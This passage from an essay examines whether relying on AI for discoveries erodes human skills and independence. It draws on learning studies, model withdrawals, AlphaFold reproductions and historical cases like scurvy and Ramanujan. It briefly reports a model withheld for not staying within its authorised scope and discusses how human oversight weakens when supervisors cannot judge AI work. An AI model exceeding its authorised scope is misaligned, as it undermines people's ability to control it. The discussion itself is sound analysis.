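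In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats a finding from a single before-and-after study as a signal that needs further testing. That seems the right way to treat the Polish result.

If the decline is real, its cost depends on how often the machine is off. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. Suppose that AI adds 8 points to the examinations in which doctors use it and takes 6 points off the rest. If doctors use it in a share p of examinations, the clinic gains overall only if

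8p > 6(1 − p), so p > 6/14 ≈ 0.43

A clinic that used AI for a third of its patients would then find fewer adenomas than one without AI. These figures come from different countries with different starting rates, so the threshold is only illustrative. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors in those trials may have become worse at working without AI, which would explain part of the 8 points.

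### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

Beginners who rely on help can miss the practice they need to develop a skill in the first place. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic in mathematics, the pupils practised on exercises, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the exercises.

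Only the practice period differed between classes. Some pupils had just their books and notes. Others used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third group used GPT Tutor, whose instructions were to give hints and withhold the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Added together, they give these scores out of 100:

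| Practised with | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The pupils with GPT Base did about 48 per cent better than the control group in practice and 17 per cent worse on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the control group in practice and about the same on the exam, so the hints seem to have prevented the harm without improving exam results.

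Bastani and colleagues think the main cause of the harm was that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. The message pupils most often sent it was "What is the answer?" Its answers were right only about half the time, so the researchers also checked whether pupils had learned its mistakes, by looking at the exam problems that matched the exercises it got wrong. They found no clear sign that its logical errors made the harm worse, but they did find a hint that its arithmetic errors had.

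Pupils who had used GPT Base did not believe they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. People who cannot tell that they are learning less have little reason to change how they use the machine.

The study covers one school and a model from 2023. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the study does not show whether the difference lasted. GPT Tutor was instructed to give hints, but teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, which may account for part of its advantage.

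More recent experiments have had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's performance while they had it, but afterwards they performed worse without it and were more likely to give up.

### Programmers who learned a new library

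Adults who already have a trade also have to learn new skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that programmers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished the coding tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

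Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or fix their code and scored about 33 per cent on average. Another twelve asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI. So the people who handed over the work seem to account for the whole gap. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more skilled to begin with. The researchers do not claim that the way of working caused the difference, and their smallest group had only two people.

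Anthropic also cautions that programmers took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so their scores may not predict what they will know in a year. The company expects a larger effect from newer tools that carry out whole tasks by themselves, because programmers do less of the work with these than with a chat window.

The pilot studies provided unplanned evidence of how willing people are to work without AI. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, 25 per cent did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

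### Students who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result for 211 American undergraduates. The students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about three-quarters of the initial gain.

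The test had five multiple-choice questions, so 6.7 points is a third of a question. Students with AI access broke the rules more often during the first test, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain. The study has two strengths: it used an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot, which is the form of AI students mostly use, and it included a delayed test, which matters because students need to remember things for longer than an hour.

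The difference from the Turkish result may be due to which part of the work the machine did. The undergraduates used AI most often to explain concepts. They spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more reading and searching, and they were tested on the topic, not on writing. In Turkey, the chatbot solved problems for the students, and the exam tested problem-solving. Among the programmers, the gap was widest in finding errors, which the assistant had largely spared them. People seem to learn less about whatever the machine does for them, but they may learn more about other things if they use the time well.

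The essays fit this explanation fairly well. When the undergraduates wrote again a week later without AI, their essays had improved in some respects, and those who had used AI to explain things tended to improve more. Those who had let AI do the writing lost the advantage it had given them in the first session. Here too, the students chose how to use AI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A profession could weaken because newcomers never learn a skill, even if nobody who has the skill loses it. Suppose careers last 35 years, people retire at a steady rate, and newcomers stop learning the skill now. After ten years, 29 per cent of the profession (10/35) would lack it, and after 35 years everybody would. People might not notice for a while, because the most senior members would still have the skill. The endoscopists in the Polish study had an average of 28 years' experience.

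### How far this applies to machine discoveries

None of these researchers tested people on a task that only a machine could do. Doctors could find adenomas long before AI, the Turkish teachers knew the answers to the exercises, and Trio comes with instructions.

The evidence about programmers applies most directly to research, because repairing a result depends on finding what is wrong with it. If chemists or mathematicians let machines deal with the errors in their work, they may be less able to repair a molecule or proof that a machine produced when it fails. The results on giving up are also relevant, because people usually fail many times before making a discovery of their own. But those trials used short tasks, and research can take years.

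The most successful safeguard, GPT Tutor's hints, is hard to apply to machine discoveries that nobody understands. The hints were good because teachers had written out the solutions and knew where pupils go wrong. Teachers cannot do the same for a discovery until somebody has explained it.

Professional Go players are the closest available example of experts who have used superhuman machines for years, and their play has improved. But they have to play their matches without the machine, so they have kept practising. A chemist whose employer cares only about the molecule has no similar requirement to work without the machine.

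On the evidence so far, premise 4 holds for many learners who let a machine do their exercises. It may also hold for experts, though perhaps only while they are using the machine. Nobody seems to have measured whether people get worse at making discoveries when machines supply them.

### Who can withdraw the machine

Premise 4 also claims that people go on relying on the machine's owner. How much this matters depends on what happens when the owner withdraws the machine, and owners withdraw models quite often. Shen and Tamkin's assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as did the ChatGPT accounts that Contractor and Reyes gave their students. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and moved users to newer models. The newer models are better for most purposes, so the loss is small, but it is larger for someone who needs GPT-4o itself, for example to replicate an experiment.

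An owner can also cut off a single customer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought the company, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor's programming tool offers models from several companies, so its users could switch to another company's model, with some inconvenience.

Developers sometimes withhold a model for safety reasons. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. As with the model that wrote October's manuscripts, outsiders have no access to lose, but they also cannot use the model.

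Rival suppliers protect people from one owner's decision to withdraw a model, but not from events that stop every supplier at once. Suppose three companies offer models that can do a job, and each has a one in ten chance of withdrawing its model in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If there is also a one in twenty chance that something stops all three, such as a government ban or a safety problem the models share, the chance of losing them all rises to just over 5 per cent. A fourth supplier would hardly reduce it.

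Rivals also help only if they can do the same work. Cursor's users have a choice because there are many good programming assistants. Other companies have reported advances in mathematics, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of their models could repair a proof written by OpenAI's unreleased model.

### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

People can end their dependence on a machine's owner by building the machine themselves. In May 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2, but it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website. It limited daily predictions, barred commercial use and allowed only a short list of small molecules, so a chemist could not use the site to test a newly designed drug. More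 than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest.

The paper did describe the program's design in detail, and scientists could download its main source of training data, the Protein Data Bank. Several groups used these to train their own versions. The start-up Chai Discovery released one in September 2024. In November, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with code and trained weights that anyone, including companies, could use, and reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code the same month, but gave the weights only to academics who applied for them. DeepMind therefore had this ability largely to itself for about half a year.

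AlphaFold's successors may be harder to reproduce. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a drug-design system that it said predicted difficult cases much better than AlphaFold 3. It published test scores but little about how the system works. Other groups can learn from the scores that better predictions are possible, which may be enough to persuade someone to fund an attempt to match them. They would still have to find the method themselves, and possibly the data.

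Reproducing a system therefore ends dependence on its owner when the method is public or easy to guess, the data are available, and somebody can afford the computing. Users still depend on machines, however. A biologist with a copy of Boltz-1 no longer needs DeepMind's permission but still cannot predict a structure without a program, and Boltz-1's weights are as hard to understand as AlphaFold's. The biologist does gain security, since nobody can switch off a copy on a laboratory's own computer.

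The same security is a problem when a model is dangerous. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not released the weights. If it had published them before finding the fault, it could not have recalled the copies.

### When AI systems lead AI research

Dependence would be hardest to escape in AI research, because people might need AI to build the next AI system and judge whether it is safe. In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

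Both figures are the company's own, and no outsider has confirmed them. The share of code measures volume, so a thousand routine lines count for more than one line with a new idea. "Leads" describes work that Claude does under human supervision. Anthropic also discloses that it used its own models to rate how much of the work they led. That may be a sensible way to classify many tasks, but it means that people already rely partly on AI to measure their reliance on it.

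Supervision is less useful if the supervisors cannot judge the work. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions with this in mind, because a programmer who cannot find errors in code cannot oversee a machine that writes it. People can also make too little use of a machine that outperforms them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors working on difficult diagnoses scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In other studies, people followed AI suggestions that were wrong. People therefore have to know when to overrule the machine as well as how to check it. A second model is a doubtful substitute for human judgement if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

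### Which measures address which loss

No single measure covers all of these losses.

| Measure | A skill fades | A beginner never learns it | Only the machine has the skill | The owner can withdraw the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without the machine | Probably helps | Helps | No effect | Makes withdrawal less harmful |
| Hints before answers | Little evidence | Helps if somebody knows the answer | Not until people have an explanation | No effect |
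| Open models | No effect | No effect | Let people question and study the machine | Solve the problem for that model |
| Published methods | No effect | Help if people can follow them | Help if people can carry them out | Help if others have the data and computing |

Practice without the machine is the oldest of these. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot, a precedent that Bastani and colleagues mention. How much practice people need is unclear. The Polish doctors each did about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it arrived, but their detection rate fell. If that fall was real, doing part of the work unaided is not enough by itself, and doctors may need longer periods without AI or some feedback on what they miss.

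Hints work best with a knowledgeable person involved. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, in which expert tutors supervised every message from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. *Research Notes*, from Stanford University, reports that on later and harder topics these pupils had a success rate of 66 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for pupils with human tutors alone and 56 per cent for those who got fixed hints. The trial was small and exploratory. *Research Notes* also describes a larger study in which an AI tool gave human tutors suggested replies, and their pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic.

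Open models and published methods are the best ways to help people learn skills that only a machine has, although neither guarantees that they will learn anything. People can run an open model on the cases that puzzle them, as Go players did with Leela Zero. A published method helps more if people can carry it out themselves, as they can with the flips used for matrix multiplication. If the method is a recipe for training a network, others can build another machine but learn little about the problem it solves.

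Practising without AI also has drawbacks, and in medicine it would put patients at risk. The trials that Zhou cites suggest that for every hundred colonoscopies doctors perform without AI to keep up their skill, about eight patients would leave with adenomas that AI would have helped to find. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recordings and checking afterwards what they had missed. Mathematicians can practise on problems that a machine has already solved, which takes only time, but they may struggle to find anyone to pay for it.

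## Earlier reliance on unexplained tools, remedies and experts

Long before computers, people relied on things they could not explain, and they usually managed well. Premise 5 therefore needs a reason why relying on a machine for discoveries would be worse. A critic could refute the premise with a past case in which people had neither the method behind a result nor an explanation of it, and came to no serious harm. Some of the best-known precedents are not such cases, because people at the time knew more than the usual accounts suggest.

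### Aspirin and the steam engine

Zittrain's main example of intellectual debt is aspirin, which he says chemists discovered in 1897 and nobody explained until 1995. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made a pure and stable form of the drug in 1897. The 1995 date is surprisingly late, because the British pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. He shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1982.

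Both dates can be right, because the explanation came in stages. Vane found which process aspirin interrupts. In 1975 American researchers found that it does this by attaching a small chemical group to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. In 1995 Patrick Loll, Daniel Picot and Michael Garavito worked out the structure of the disabled enzyme and saw how aspirin blocks the channel that the enzyme's raw material passes through. Zittrain probably means this last step. For most purposes Vane's answer was enough, so the wait for an explanation was 74 years instead of 98.

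During those 74 years, people made aspirin and found new uses for it without knowing how it worked. Chemists could make it in a single step from salicylic acid, which they already had. After the First World War cut Australia off from German supplies, a Melbourne pharmacist, George Nicholas, made aspirin pure enough to sell in 1915. In the late 1940s Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after a tonsil operation bled more than he expected. He guessed that aspirin might prevent the clots that cause heart attacks, and began prescribing it to middle-aged men. Large trials later showed that it helps people who have already had a heart attack.

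The explanation was still useful. Aspirin disables the enzyme permanently, and platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, cannot make more of it, so a small daily dose is enough. After biologists found that the enzyme comes in two forms, chemists designed painkillers that act mainly on one of them and are easier on the stomach. These drugs still needed testing, even though their mechanism was known. One of them, Vioxx, turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004.

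The steam engine also came before its theory. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine. He knew in outline why it worked: steam condensed in a cylinder and left a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the air pushed the piston down. But nobody knew how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat until 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the limit depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold parts. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

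efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

where both temperatures start from absolute zero, −273 °C. A boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C give 1 − 313/373, or 16 per cent. A boiler at 180 °C gives 1 − 313/453, or 31 per cent, so it pays to use hotter steam at higher pressure.

Cornish mine engineers had already learned this by trial. From 1811 they published monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. They copied the best engines and roughly tripled the average in about thirty years. They could not have started much earlier, because until 1800 James Watt and his business partner used a patent to stop rivals from altering the steam engine.

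Neither case fully supports the critic's argument. The Cornish engineers built, ran and repaired their engines, so they had a method for making better ones and lacked only a theory. Hoffmann modified a known remedy and tested the result, a method any chemist of his time could have used.

### Manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a closer parallel, because people had no explanation for the process that made it safe and no record of how it was discovered. This starchy root feeds about 500 million people, and its bitter varieties contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. In the Amazon, people scrape and grate the root, wash the pulp, boil the liquid that runs off, leave the solids for about two days and then bake them. Nobody knows how people first arrived at this process, according to The Conversation.

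University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* explains that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich begins a chapter of *The Secret of Our Success* with manioc. He calls the way manioc is processed causally opaque, meaning that someone who does it cannot easily work out what each step is for. He imagines a mother who tries to find out for herself. She discovers that a shorter process removes the bitter taste, and she spends the time she saves on her children. Years or decades later, her family begins to show signs of chronic cyanide poisoning. New Liturgical Movement (2021) quotes the passage in which Henrich writes, "Individual learning does not pay here".

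Biochemists can now explain why her shortcut fails. The plant keeps a compound called linamarin apart from an enzyme that breaks it down. *Konzo*, a review of a paralytic disease linked to cassava, describes how damage to the root brings the two together and releases cyanide. Grating therefore releases the cyanide early enough for it to evaporate or wash away. Boiling or frying whole pieces usually leaves half or more of the cyanide, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, probably because the heat destroys the enzyme before it has broken down the linamarin.

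Someone who knows this can design a shortcut that works. The Australian chemist Howard Bradbury proposed mixing cassava flour with water and leaving it in a thin layer for a few hours, so that the enzyme can finish breaking down the linamarin and the gas can escape. Henrich's imaginary mother could only have found this method by luck, because a family that gets it wrong may not fall ill for years.

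The evidence that people in the Amazon came to no harm is reasonable but incomplete. *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* argues that Henrich does not show that poisoning was absent there. It also quotes a researcher who found none of the African cassava disorders among the Tukanoans or other indigenous groups in the region, and raises the possibility that their bodies have adapted to cyanide. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin question whether manioc is a case of blind copying at all. Bitterness is a useful warning of cyanide, so people had a rough test of their own and may have been copying less blindly than Henrich supposes. However, that test would not have caught the mother's mistake.

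Traders took cassava from South America to Africa, but Henrich says they did not take the Amazonian method of processing it. Africans developed their own methods, many of them effective. But *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo still suffer from konzo, which paralyses the legs, and that cyanide from cassava also impairs children's thinking. Poverty explains part of this, since konzo strikes people who eat little besides bitter cassava. Still, cassava seems to have been safest where people kept following the whole recipe, and the example counts against premise 5 mainly for as long as they do so.

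### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Henrich's view implies that a technology can get better over generations even if nobody who improves it understands it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this on French students with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Students could set the weight on each of its four spokes at any of 12 positions. The wheel rolled faster if the weights were close to the hub, which makes a wheel easier to spin, or if they were unbalanced in a way that gave it a quicker start.

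The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed their last two settings and speeds to the next student in the chain. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, closing more than 70 per cent of the gap to the maximum of about 154. After their attempts, students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5.

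In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. This made no clear difference to the speed but changed what students tried. Most theories covered only one of the two factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better than students who inherited no theory, but they understood the other factor worse, apparently because they stopped experimenting with it.

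Other researchers soon challenged the claim that understanding had not improved. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues noted that Derex's test let students answer "no difference", which was never correct. Students who assumed that each of the three answers was right equally often would have lost about a third of their marks. Osiurak's team built its own wheel in Lyon, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding did improve as the wheels got faster. A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, found the same result when students received only partial information from their predecessors.

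A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains and marked the written theories for quality (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). The theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on Derex's test were not linked to wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues call the test flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. The last person in each chain wrote a worse theory, probably because they knew nobody would read it.

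Even in Derex's experiment, the students did not choose settings at random. Morin told Scientific American, for *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that the students had some understanding, though imperfect, and had avoided pointless adjustments. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, still thinks the evidence favours the view that technology improves mainly through culture.

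Whichever side is right, people improved the wheel quickly though they understood the physics poorly, because every participant could change the wheel and see the effect within about a minute. If an AI system designs an alloy or a catalyst that a laboratory can vary and test as easily, people could improve it in the same way. The comparison is much weaker for a proof, where a small change usually invalidates a step, or for a drug that takes years to test.

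### How the British navy lost its cure for scurvy

Scurvy shows what can happen to a result that everybody can use if its explanation is wrong. A lack of vitamin C causes the disease, which once killed more sailors than battle did. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sick sailors a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered far faster than the others. Lind did not see how important this was, and he later recommended a syrup made by heating the juice, a process that destroys much of the vitamin. But from 1795 the navy issued lemon juice to its ships, and scurvy almost disappeared from the fleet.

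Doctors thought lemon juice worked against scurvy because it was acidic. In the 1860s the navy changed from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Limes are at least as acidic, so by this theory they should have worked as well. Fresh lime juice has only about a quarter of the effect of lemon juice, and suppliers stored and processed it in ways that removed most of that effect. Nobody noticed at first, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop.

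Scurvy still broke out on polar expeditions. It struck the British Arctic expedition of 1875 even though its ships carried lime juice. Over the next decades, many doctors lost faith in citrus and blamed bacterial poisons in badly preserved meat. Robert Falcon Scott's men had scurvy in the Antarctic in 1902, more than a century after the Royal Navy had practically eliminated it.

Researchers rediscovered how to prevent scurvy partly by luck. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, two Norwegian researchers studying a different disease, fed guinea pigs on grain and found that they developed scurvy. Guinea pigs are among the few animals that cannot make their own vitamin C, so scientists could use them to compare how well foods prevented scurvy in weeks. In 1918 researchers in London used guinea pigs to show how weakly lime juice protected against the disease, and in 1932 chemists identified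 the vitamin.

The navy lost its cure for scurvy because it changed one ingredient without knowing which property was important, and had no quick way to check. No owner ever withheld lemons, and sailors could have bought them at any time. The case supports both premise 3 and premise 5. A hospital would be making the same kind of mistake if it altered the dose of a drug discovered by a machine because of a plausible but mistaken account of why the drug works.

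### Ramanujan's notebooks

Mathematicians have suddenly lost a source of unexplained results before, when Srinivasa Ramanujan died in India in 1920, aged 32. He was a largely self-taught clerk in Madras when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in January 1913, enclosing about 120 theorems, almost all without proofs. He later spent five years in England. His notebooks contain more than 3,000 results, also mostly without proofs, partly because paper was expensive and he did his working on a slate.

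One of his discoveries concerned the numbers in front of the powers of q when someone multiplies out this product:

q(1 − q)^24 (1 − q²)^24 (1 − q³)^24 … = q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1,472q⁴ + 4,830q⁵ − 6,048q⁶ + …

The number in front of qⁿ is called τ(n), so τ(2) is −24 and τ(3) is 252. Ramanujan noticed that τ(6) = τ(2) × τ(3) = −24 × 252 = −6,048, and that the same rule holds for any two numbers with no common factor. He also conjectured that for every prime number p, τ(p) is at most 2p^(11/2), ignoring the sign. For p = 2, the limit is about 90.5 and the value is 24.

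Anybody could check such claims for small numbers, but proving them took new mathematics. Louis Mordell proved the multiplication rule in 1917, with a technique that Erich Hecke later developed into a standard tool of number theory. Pierre Deligne proved the limit on size in 1974, as a consequence of a major theorem. In his last letter to Hardy, Ramanujan gave 17 examples of what he called mock theta functions, without clearly defining them. In 2002 Sander Zwegers, a Dutch doctoral student, explained what they had in common, which allowed mathematicians to construct as many more as they liked.

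Proving the rest took decades. Bruce Berndt, an American mathematician, started on the notebooks in the 1970s and published the last of five volumes in 1998. He found few serious errors. George Andrews had meanwhile found another bundle of Ramanujan's pages in a Cambridge library, and he and Berndt finished five volumes on those in 2018.

When Ramanujan died, mathematicians lost the source of these results, as they would if a company withdrew its model. They could still use and check the results, and in time they learned to extend them. This is good evidence against the more pessimistic versions of the dependence argument. Ramanujan himself had learned much of his mathematics from largely unexplained results, in a book by the tutor George Carr that listed about 5,000 of them with little or no proof.

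The comparison with AI has limits, though. Hardy could question Ramanujan in person for five years, and together they developed a method for estimating certain sums that mathematicians still use. Hardy also found that one claim in the first letter, a formula for counting primes, was wrong because Ramanujan had overlooked some of the points where the zeta function equals zero. No further notebooks arrived while others were working through the old ones.

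### What patent law requires

Governments have long had to decide how much an inventor must reveal. In the United States, an inventor may keep a method private or apply for a patent, which gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling the invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In return, section 112 of the patent statute requires a description clear and complete enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. The inventor must also describe the best way they know of carrying it out, although since 2011 failing to do so has not been grounds for cancelling a patent.

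Section 112 requires the result and a recipe for producing it, but not an explanation. In 1911 the Supreme Court held, in a case about rubber tyres, that an inventor need not understand the scientific principles behind the invention. Section 103 provides that "Patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made", so an inventor who succeeded by luck or by trying a thousand compounds has the same rights as one who reasoned it out. Congress added that provision in 1952, after courts had begun to look for a flash of genius.

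Under this standard, a company that used a secret model to design a drug would have to publish the molecule and how to make it, but not the model. It could not claim much more than that molecule. In 2023, in *Amgen v. Sanofi*, the Supreme Court ruled against Amgen, which had described 26 antibodies and claimed every antibody with the same effect. Amgen had explained how to look for the others, but the court thought this left scientists to find them by trial and error.

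Patent law therefore supports the critics of premise 5, since it has long treated a recipe without an explanation as a fair exchange for a patent. But this bargain assumes that other people can keep inventing. If only the owners of a few models could find new drugs, the public would still receive every recipe but would have to wait for those owners to find the next one. Nobody can patent a mathematical truth, so the bargain also doesn't cover theorems, and OpenAI had no legal reason to publish its proofs.

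### Whitehead, Plato and Hardwig

The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilisation advances by increasing the number of "operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He was writing about notation. A clerk can add a column of Arabic numerals by habit, but adding Roman numerals would take real effort. Whitehead compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

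Whitehead's argument is a good defence of using a calculator but a weaker defence of using a machine that makes discoveries. A clerk who uses a calculator can do the operation without it and could learn the reason for it from a textbook. Whitehead also wanted people to save their thought for decisive moments, and finding a new theorem is one of them. He might reply that if a machine takes over the search, people can save their thought for choosing what to search for.

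In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory. The king replies that people will stop exercising their memories, and that readers will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a written text, like a painting, cannot answer questions, and that it only repeats the same words.

He was probably right that people would memorise less. Few people now know an epic poem by heart, though most would call this a good exchange. Readers also keep the ability to read, and can copy a text and take it with them. The complaint that texts cannot answer questions applies more to OpenAI's published proofs than to a chatbot, which will answer as many questions as people like, though its answers may not describe how it reached a result.

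The philosopher John Hardwig made the most direct case against premise 5, although he was not writing about machines. In 1985 he discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for all of it. He reasoned that either nobody knew the result, or only the group knew it, or a person can know something without having the evidence for it. He favoured the third option. He thought that people who believe a doctor or an engineer are in the same position, and that they would be foolish to insist on working everything out for themselves.

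But Hardwig set a condition for relying on an expert who relies on another expert. He wrote that the chain "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". In the physics paper he used as an example, somebody had built each detector and somebody had analysed each set of data. A theorem that a machine has proved in a million lines of Lean meets this condition only loosely, because possibly no person has read the evidence. Anyone can still run the checking program on the proof, and that seems enough to justify believing the theorem. For an untested prediction from a neural network, the chain may have no such endpoint.

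### Whether an opaque machine can replace an expert

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen (2023) argues that such cases undermine the trust that science needs. She distinguishes trust from reliance because a person can betray us, while a thing can only disappoint us. Scientists have to trust each other because they cannot repeat each other's work. They accept an instrument they don't understand if somebody else understands it and will answer for it, just as someone who crosses a bridge, in her example, is trusting the engineers.

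Koskinen argues that nobody is in the engineers' position with the most complex AI systems, because even the developers do not fully understand how these systems reach their outputs. Her example of what can go wrong is a small printed patch, designed in 2018, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that looked more plausible. She doubts that treating the scientist and the machine as a single knower helps, because the scientist still cannot explain the machine's part to colleagues. Like Duede in his work on discovery, she exempts systems that only suggest ideas for people to test.

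Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. The parents of a three-year-old often cannot tell why he did something, but they are normally liable for the damage he causes. Scientists do not fully understand their own minds either, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. They deal with this through training, peer review and attempts to repeat results. Peters thinks developers can test and control their models in a similar way. He adds that many scientific uses of AI do not need opaque models, and he warns that Koskinen's argument could help companies escape responsibility by implying that nobody can answer for what they build.

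The child is not a very good example, because paying for a broken window is different from vouching for the child's account of it. The comparison with scientists' own minds is better, but Koskinen had partly anticipated it, arguing that what goes on in a chemist's head is unimportant as long as the chemist can give public reasons that others can examine. Peters answers that programs can also produce plausible reasons after the fact. This disagreement does not have to be settled in general, because Koskinen's problem arises only where outsiders cannot test a machine's claim directly. There they have to rely on the developers' tests, and Peters himself says that developers and scientists have not yet agreed on the necessary rules and audits.

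Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains why neural networks resemble neither instruments nor experts. He divides instruments into those that depend on a physical process and those, such as computer simulations, that depend on a theory. People could rely on the first kind without understanding how they worked because a physical cause connected the reading to the thing being measured. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody could properly explain how lenses bend light, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. Scientists can rely on the second kind because they know the principles behind the calculation and the conditions in which they apply.

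Duede argues that a neural network used for prediction has neither basis, because no physical process connects its output with the protein or the patient, and nobody knows which principles its calculation follows. It also differs from an expert, who can give reasons that other experts can evaluate. A good record on test cases is not enough by itself, because several networks may do equally well on the tests and then behave differently in use. Duede still thinks scientists can have good grounds for relying on such systems, though these grounds are of a new kind that philosophers have yet to describe.

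His contrast with telescopes may be a little too sharp. A trained network is also fixed, and can give the same output for the same input every time. Physical instruments fail outside their range too. Mercury freezes at −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer can't measure the coldest days of a Siberian winter. The important difference is that a manufacturer can state the thermometer's limits as two temperatures, but nobody can write such a short list for a network that depends on thousands of features of its input.

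### What is different now

The historical cases may differ from today's in four ways. People held the recipes themselves. Either some human expert understood a thing or everyone was equally ignorant of it. Unexplained results came slowly. People also kept the ability to make their own discoveries.

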